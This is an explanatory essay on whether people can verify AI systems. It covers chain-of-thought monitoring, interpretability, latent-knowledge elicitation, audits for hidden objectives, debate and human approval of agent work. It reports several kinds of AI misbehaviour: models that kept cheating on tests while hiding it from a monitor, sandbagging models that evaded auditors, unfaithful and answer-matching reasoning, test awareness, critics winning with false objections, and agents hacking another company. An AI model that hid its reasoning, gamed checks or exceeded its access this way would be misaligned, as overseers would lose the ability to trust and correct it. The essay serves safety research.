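An imperfect chain of thought can still help detect cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model they were training to write programs, which sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to. A weaker model that read this text caught 95% of one set of cheats, compared with 60% when it saw only the first model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without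 writing about it. Developers who use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have to avoid training the model to make that text look good.

Even without such training, the text may become hard to read, because rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't train it to write clear English along the way. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, in which words such as "watchers", "overshadow" and "disclaim" kept appearing where they made little sense.

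A bigger problem is that more recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what the leading developers have disclosed. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

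According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. A looped model can run the same part of its network several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. This weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning.

The loss would matter in practice. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman want developers to let qualified outsiders read the raw chains of thought and examine the model's basic design. They also want developers to report how readable and faithful the chains of thought are, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much better it does with them than with the model's actions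 alone. They found that no leading developer reports all of this, although each item has been reported by at least one.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

If the written reasoning is unreliable, people can try to look inside the model, an approach called **interpretability**. A language model is a network of artificial neurons, each of which is a number calculated from other numbers. Researchers can read every one of these numbers, but a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the numbers mean little by themselves.

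Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by building a partial substitute for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute imitates the model using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others and how they led to the next word.

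They used this method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum must end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. They explain that the model learned the two skills, adding and describing addition, in different ways. Its training text contains many human descriptions of carrying the 1, and it imitates them.

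The description is unfaithful, but anyone who follows it can still verify that 36 + 59 is 95. It would be much less useful for predicting which sums the model will get wrong, because a system that estimates is likely to make different mistakes from one that carries digits.

In another example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the 4 and chosen 0.8 to reach it. Someone with a calculator could have caught the false step without looking inside the model, since the cosine is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees, but they would have needed the graph to see that the model had chosen the number to match the user's answer.

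### Testing an account of the internals

An attribution graph is also an explanation, and it could be wrong because it describes the substitute, which doesn't match the original model exactly. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original.

The main test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph suggests that it gets from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced the capital of California.

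A good account should also predict behaviour that it wasn't designed to explain. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was predicting the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An account that just happened to fit 36 + 59 would probably not have predicted this change.

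Some interpretability methods have failed simpler tests. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that draw heatmaps, which are supposed to show the parts of a picture that affected a network's decision. When they replaced the network's learned values with random ones, some methods still drew almost the same heatmap, so those heatmaps can't have shown much about what the network had learned. It also helps to test a method on a case where researchers already know the answer, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does for attribution graphs.

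Experiments that change a model's internal activity can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a change can alter the model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The experiment then seems to confirm an account of how the model normally works, even though the change made the model work differently.

The answer needs an explanation, the explanation needs a test, and the test might need an explanation of its own, but the chain ends when a test predicts something people can observe directly. People don't need a theory of features to see whether the model printed "Sacramento". This is why Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as their most important evidence.

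This way of stopping the regress is limited because the tests cover only the prompts that researchers have tried. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A tested graph can therefore give good evidence that a certain process contributed to an answer. It gives much weaker evidence that nothing else did, and the manager choosing a supplier would want to know whether anything else did.

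### The vault and the fooled camera

People could try to train a model to report the information it holds, instead of tracing its calculations. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explained why this is hard and called the problem **eliciting latent knowledge**.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. But a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. To predict the video correctly, the AI may have to represent both the theft and the picture. The AI then contains the information that the diamond is gone, while the people watching see a diamond.

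The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

| What happens | A reporter that gives the AI's knowledge | A reporter that predicts what people would believe |
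|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera works | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two cases correctly, so the training data contain cases like these. Nothing in the data favours the honest reporter over the one that imitates human beliefs. If people mislabel a few cases because something has fooled them, training will favour the imitator, since the honest reporter will be penalised for its correct answers on those cases.

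Christiano and colleagues doubt that training would find the honest reporter by favoring simpler reporters. The AI may represent the vault in terms that have no straightforward connection to the word "diamond", and translating those terms could be harder than predicting what a person watching a video would think. For each training method they considered, they described a situation in which it could fail. They then offered prizes for better ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but didn't get a solution to the whole problem.

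Researchers have made more progress on easier versions of the problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to extract knowledge from a model without using human labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so they searched the model's internals for a pattern that gave opposite verdicts on the two. The answers they got this way were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than those the models gave when asked.

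But negating a statement can also flip things other than its truth, such as whether a given person would agree with it. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a character's opinion to each prompt, and the method often picked out that opinion instead of the truth. In the vault example, the method could likewise pick out what people watching the video would believe.

Also in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still find the right answer inside the model. When Bob appeared, the model's own answers became worse at separating true statements from false ones. By one measure, the best probe recovered 89% of that loss, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. This is encouraging because it means a model's internals can contain the truth while its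 output is false. But the researchers could measure the probe's success because they already knew the right answers. In the case of the vault, people have to rely on the reporter without being able to measure its success.

### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors can test their methods by trying to find something another team has hidden. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model on documents describing 52 invented biases in the programs that rate AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some the researchers hadn't trained it to exploit, and even added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

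Four teams had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it but not what. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This was a real success, but the task was easier because the training data included documents that described the biases. A team could find those documents by searching for the right words. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident would probably not have been trained on such documents.

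Auditors do worse when the other team works harder to hide what it trained a model to do. In late 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute described a game in which one team trained some models to do badly on purpose and another team tried to identify them, but couldn't do so reliably. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team couldn't identify them from their answers. Probes of the models' internals looked more promising but also made mistakes.

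Auditors also may not benefit from access to a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. An AI auditor did best with tools that helped it question the models in varied ways and gained less from tools for examining their internals.

These exercises matter because the value of a clean audit depends on how often the audit would catch a bad model. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

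| Chance that the audit would catch a harmful objective | Chance of a harmful objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

An audit that would catch only one harmful objective in ten is little better than no audit. Planting such objectives is the best available way to estimate what share an audit would catch, but the estimate may be too high if real objectives are harder to find than planted ones.

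The rate will also be lower if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic now looks for signs of this inside its models. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to the model's choices. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

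The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company doesn't say how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, because a model that thinks it is being tested might become more careful, or might take a risk it considers imaginary. Researchers can investigate this by intervening, as they did with Texas and California. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

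### METR's judgement of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims the company didn't intend. The argument begins with the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't deliberately get around the company's oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because the fact that nobody has seen serious misbehaviour is much weaker evidence that there isn't any if a model could hide it. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models might be better at hiding misbehaviour, or more aware of tests, than it believes.

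METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already raised the second of these concerns in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's tests would reveal misalignment in a model that could tell it was being tested.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also thought the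 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication. Those conclusions are unflattering to Anthropic, so the company's power to block the review gives little reason to doubt them.

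A judgement that rests on what models can't yet do has to be made again for each more capable model. It is also about catastrophes, and a model far too weak to cause one could still recommend the wrong supplier because of a line in a brochure.

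## Can other AI systems help people judge an answer they cannot follow?

The manager choosing between two suppliers could ask a second AI system to read the same 400 documents and argue for the supplier that the first system rejected. Its best argument would be the line of tiny print in the brochure. She could then look for that line herself without reading the other 399 documents.

**Scalable oversight** is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have tried using AI to help, by making systems argue with each other, training a system to write for a weaker reader, or asking a system for criticism.

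### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two equally capable AI systems. Each system answers a question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. If honest answers tend to win, people could use the systems' opening answers after enough training, without holding a debate each time.

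That depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they show how a lie can be easy to refute even when the full calculation is far too long for the judge to follow.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The right answer is 25, but Alice says 26. Bob makes her split the range in half and say how many primes are in each half. Her two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half the same way.

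| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 | |

Without knowing the true counts, the judge checks that each pair of figures adds up and then checks the last line. Since 91 is 7 × 13, it isn't prime, and Alice loses. If Alice had said 25 and split it honestly, Bob would have had no wrong half to choose. The same method would settle the number of primes below a trillion in 40 splits. It also works for other long calculations. Alice gives the result at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half until they disagree about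 a single step.

### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge who works in polynomial time, if both debaters play optimally. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but they require the verifier to ask random questions about polynomials. A debate can be much more natural. For example, the debaters can settle whether the first player can force a win in Hex by playing the game, and the judge looks at who won.

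The best possible play may need unlimited computing power. For example, if Bob can't count primes himself, he doesn't know which half to challenge. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the final step, but Irving and colleagues worry that real judges may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle everything in PSPACE.

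"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, which used a small image classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one side argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The right digit beat all nine wrong digits for 88.9% of the images. But neither side could lie about a pixel, unlike people arguing in words, who can lie about almost anything.

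### Experiments with hidden stories

Early experiments with people couldn't use questions beyond human ability, because the researchers needed to know the answers. They hid information from the judge instead. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked human judges to answer multiple-choice questions about long stories they hadn't read. Two human debaters had read the story and could quote from it. For comparison, other judges dealt with a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, with people or weaker models as the judges.

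| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 88% | 60% with neither the story nor a debate |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker models | 76% | 48% with neither the story nor a debate |

Part of this improvement came from the quotations, which gave judges facts they had no other way to learn. Later in 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton added maths, programming and logic problems that the judge, a weaker model, could see in full. The judge still did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when it answered alone.

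In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger experiment with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 people about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

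Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This is good evidence that debate can change the minds of people who are wrong, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy. The two groups finished only nine points apart, and with about 100 people in each, that gap could be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two answers. The best result came from combining several people's votes and giving confident people more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

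Debate had a less predictable effect on AI judges. It improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, but the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model could therefore get worse judgments than the same model would have made without debate.

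Some evidence suggests that honesty gives a debater an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before asking them to debate, and found that they were more persuasive when defending those opinions. However, this advantage would help an honest debater whose beliefs are false as much as one whose beliefs are true.

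### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew where Alice's mistake was. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he can't know where it is. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong.

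Alice now splits her claim into two statements, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If Bob guesses, he has to guess right at every split. His chance of having done so after only 20 splits is about one in a million, and hundreds more remain.

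This is an **obfuscated argument**, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. A judge could learn to distrust this particular trick with factors, but the same problem occurs in other arguments. When people held experimental debates about physics problems, dishonest debaters could often hide a mistake in a long argument that looked much like an honest one, and the honest side could say only that there was a mistake somewhere.

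The judge can't simply believe that complaint, because a dishonest debater can make it about a sound argument. She also can't rely on checking a few steps. If an argument has 100 steps, she is 99% sure of each, and mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is only about 37%. But if she rejects every argument like this, she will reject many sound ones.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power. But a system that wrote a large program would have to explain every part of it in advance, and debate was appealing largely because it would make such a full explanation unnecessary.

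### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's job so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. In their version, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob says how likely each of these is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with the claim she picked, until a person can judge what remains.

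Alice earns a reward when Bob's probability estimates turn out to be inconsistent or wrong in the direction she predicted. Suppose she offers ten smaller claims and neither of them knows which one is false. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, he will be off by about one percentage point, so she can't earn much from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

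However, Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob could be only slightly wrong about each, doubting it by 10%, and still reject the conclusion completely. The method therefore requires a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the parts can't produce a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. Even if as many as a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, most of the rest would still favour the drug. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to be badly wrong about many of the studies, and Alice could catch him.

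An honest Alice can win if her argument is stable and she can answer every part of it correctly. A dishonest Alice gains nothing on average, whether or not her argument is stable, if Bob has somewhat more computing power than she has. So when an argument isn't stable, the method rejects some true conclusions but still doesn't reward false ones. The method is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, because a single false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could check proof steps in Lean and use probabilities only for uncertain evidence.

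These theorems are about average rewards, so they don't guarantee that the judge will get any particular debate right. The July 2026 version fixes the theorems by correcting a mistake in how an earlier preprint defined stability. Nobody seems to have reported training language models with the full method.

### Training a model to be checked

A developer can also train a model to write answers that a weaker reader can follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with primary-school maths problems, using a large model as the prover and a small one as the verifier. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to predict from a written solution whether the answer was right. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the verifier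 accepted. They trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution.

The sneaky solutions keep the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, and it became harder to fool as training continued. Human checkers with little time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the researchers had trained the prover with a small model as the verifier, not a person. But the checkers, who hadn't trained on earlier sneaky solutions as the verifier had, became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones.

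When the researchers rewarded the prover only for right answers, its solutions became harder to check. Also requiring solutions that the verifier would accept made them clearer, but accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with the first approach. The method also needs an answer key for training, which people won't have for the questions where they most need help.

A more recent experiment did not use the answer key during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. In the simple version, the model wrote a solution and got a reward if the judge accepted it as correct. Like the models trained on human approval, it learned to win approval without being right. The judge's ratings kept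 rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell.

In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided. With this critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
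| Rewards from an answer key | 77.3% |

The two-point improvement is small. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak in the debate version, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic could also win by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although some good objections need more space. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers add some restriction of this kind. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false objections.

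### Surviving criticism

Critiques can also help people without any training game. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find bugs in computer code. It caught many bugs but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

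A single critique may provide most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of the pairs, the critic raised the weaker model's accuracy by 7 to 16 points, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, mainly because the weaker model accepted fewer wrong answers. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

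In the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both problems before relying on a critic. This account of when critics help is a promising guess, since it rests on only five pairs, but it agrees with the experiments on explanations, where readers did best when they could compare what they were told with something else.

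*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes defining a correct answer as one in which no critic can identify a specific error that a judge confirms. The reason is that tests of AI ability need an answer key, and people may soon be unable to write one for the hardest questions. A judge who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas.

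To test this, researchers had eight models each write a question and an answer for each of 44 areas of mathematics. They dropped a question if any other model refuted its answer or showed that the question was badly posed. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question tried to refute their answers. A critic could also object that an answer skipped too much for anyone to check it. Without this rule, a model could protect a wrong answer by being vague.

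Other models judged the disputes, and people decided only when those models disagreed. The resulting ranking of the eight models was similar to their rankings on three sets of human-written competition problems, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger critic might later refute it. As with a clean audit of a model, survival is stronger evidence that the answer is right if the critics usually find mistakes when there are any.

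### When the helpers make the same mistake

The line of tiny print in the supplier's brochure could also influence the second adviser, and then neither adviser would mention it to the manager.

Suppose each of several AI checkers misses 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, adding checkers quickly makes a miss very unlikely. But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a weakness they all share, so that 5% of wrong answers fool every one of them:

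| Number of checkers | Wrong answers that fool them all, if mistakes are unrelated | Wrong answers that fool them all, if they share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

Checkers after the second barely reduce the risk. With three checkers, the risk is really one in twenty, but someone who assumed their mistakes were unrelated would put it at one in a thousand.

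AI models are likely to share weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same text and often use one model's output to train another. In the position paper *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that if training consistently teaches a model an error, asking it again will only reproduce the error. They want AI systems to write down the patterns of reasoning they rely on, so that people can check each pattern once and record the result for others. The paper offers no measurements, and the size of the problem probably varies a lot by subject.

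The experiment by Marro and colleagues shows how hard it is to measure mistakes that models share. They compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found contradictions in 4.2% of them, which means that at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the strongest models the figure was at most 0.4%, which they take as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. They may be right, but two models that make the same mistake give matching answers, so this comparison would miss the errors they share. It also relied on a language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which answers contradicted each other.

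Panels of AI judges seem to do better when they mix different models. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, instructed some to begin with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, and let them discuss a debate they had read. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the accuracy of the single-model panels. However, the judges on the mixed panels were also given different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the variety of models may not explain all of the improvement. Models from different companies can also share a weakness if they learned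 from the same sources.

Having people review only the cases on which AI judges disagree is a sensible way to save human effort, but it can miss mistakes that all the judges share. In the main experiment by Marro and colleagues, the AI judges agreed to uphold 566 criticisms of answers and to reject 10. People settled the other 44, on which the judges disagreed. If all the judges made the same mistake about a criticism, no person saw it. People also didn't see the answers that the AI critics had wrongly accepted.

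People could find some of these errors by also checking a random sample of the cases on which every AI system agreed. They would need to do more than read the same argument, because it may convince them for the same bad reason it convinced the AI systems. They could run a program on unusual inputs, have a mathematical step checked in Lean, or repeat a measurement.

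## What does human approval mean when the approver cannot follow the work?

However much checking AI systems do, organisations usually want a person to give final approval. Suppose an AI agent asks a developer for permission to delete a folder called "cache". She understands the command, but she doesn't know whether another program keeps its only copy of the customers' invoices in that folder, and finding out might take an hour. The agent is waiting and the folder sounds unimportant, so she clicks "approve".

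Lumbroso points out that if oversight requires only a yes or a no, someone who understands nothing about the work can provide it. Oversight that depends on understanding is much harder, because the approver has to know what the agent did and why. A quick approval can still be a real decision if the approver has read the reasons. Lumbroso calls an approval a rubber stamp when the approver would have said yes whatever the request contained.

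To tell the two apart, Lumbroso wants the agent to state, for every important choice, what would have reversed it. The agent might write that it chose this folder because no program has used it for a month, and that it would have kept the folder otherwise. The developer can check that in seconds without studying the whole system.

An agent could also invent a condition that sounds good, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the agent's record and predicts what the agent would do if, say, a program had used the folder yesterday. The tester then gives the same model the original task, once with that change and once without it, and hides the record both times. If the prediction fails, the stated condition may not have affected the choice, or the model may just be erratic. If the prediction succeeds, the record is a good guide to the model's behaviour, but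 the folder may still be unsafe to delete. Lumbroso illustrates the idea with case histories and doesn't claim to have controlled evidence for it.

### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used AI agents at work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the code, they relied on four shortcuts:

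- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they all "looked legit". He did more work than someone who clicks "approve" without looking, but he may not have been much more likely to find a mistake.

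Another developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This resembles accepting a Lean proof after reading only the formal statement. But unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case included in the statement, a test suite covers only the cases someone thought of.

Dhanorkar and colleagues did the interviews in July and August 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Of the 17 people interviewed, 12 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The interviews are good evidence that skilled people take these shortcuts, but we can't tell from them how often the shortcuts fail.

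He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured how code review changed at a software company after its chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5.

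| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were commenting on roughly two-thirds more changes than before. But about nine times as many changes went without human review.

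The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. So reviewing less may have done little harm, or the company may not have noticed the harm yet.

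Other evidence suggests that this company isn't unusual. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for the rest. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) doesn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume.

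### When checking costs more than doing

In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, people can safely delegate a task if they can afford to check the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating tasks. The cost of checking falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long people have to wait to see the consequences. The model divides work into four zones, which the examples here illustrate:

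| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe: converting a spreadsheet to another format | Runaway risk: choosing investments for a pension due in 40 years |
| **Hard to automate** | Human craft: repairing a violin | Tacit: bringing up a child |

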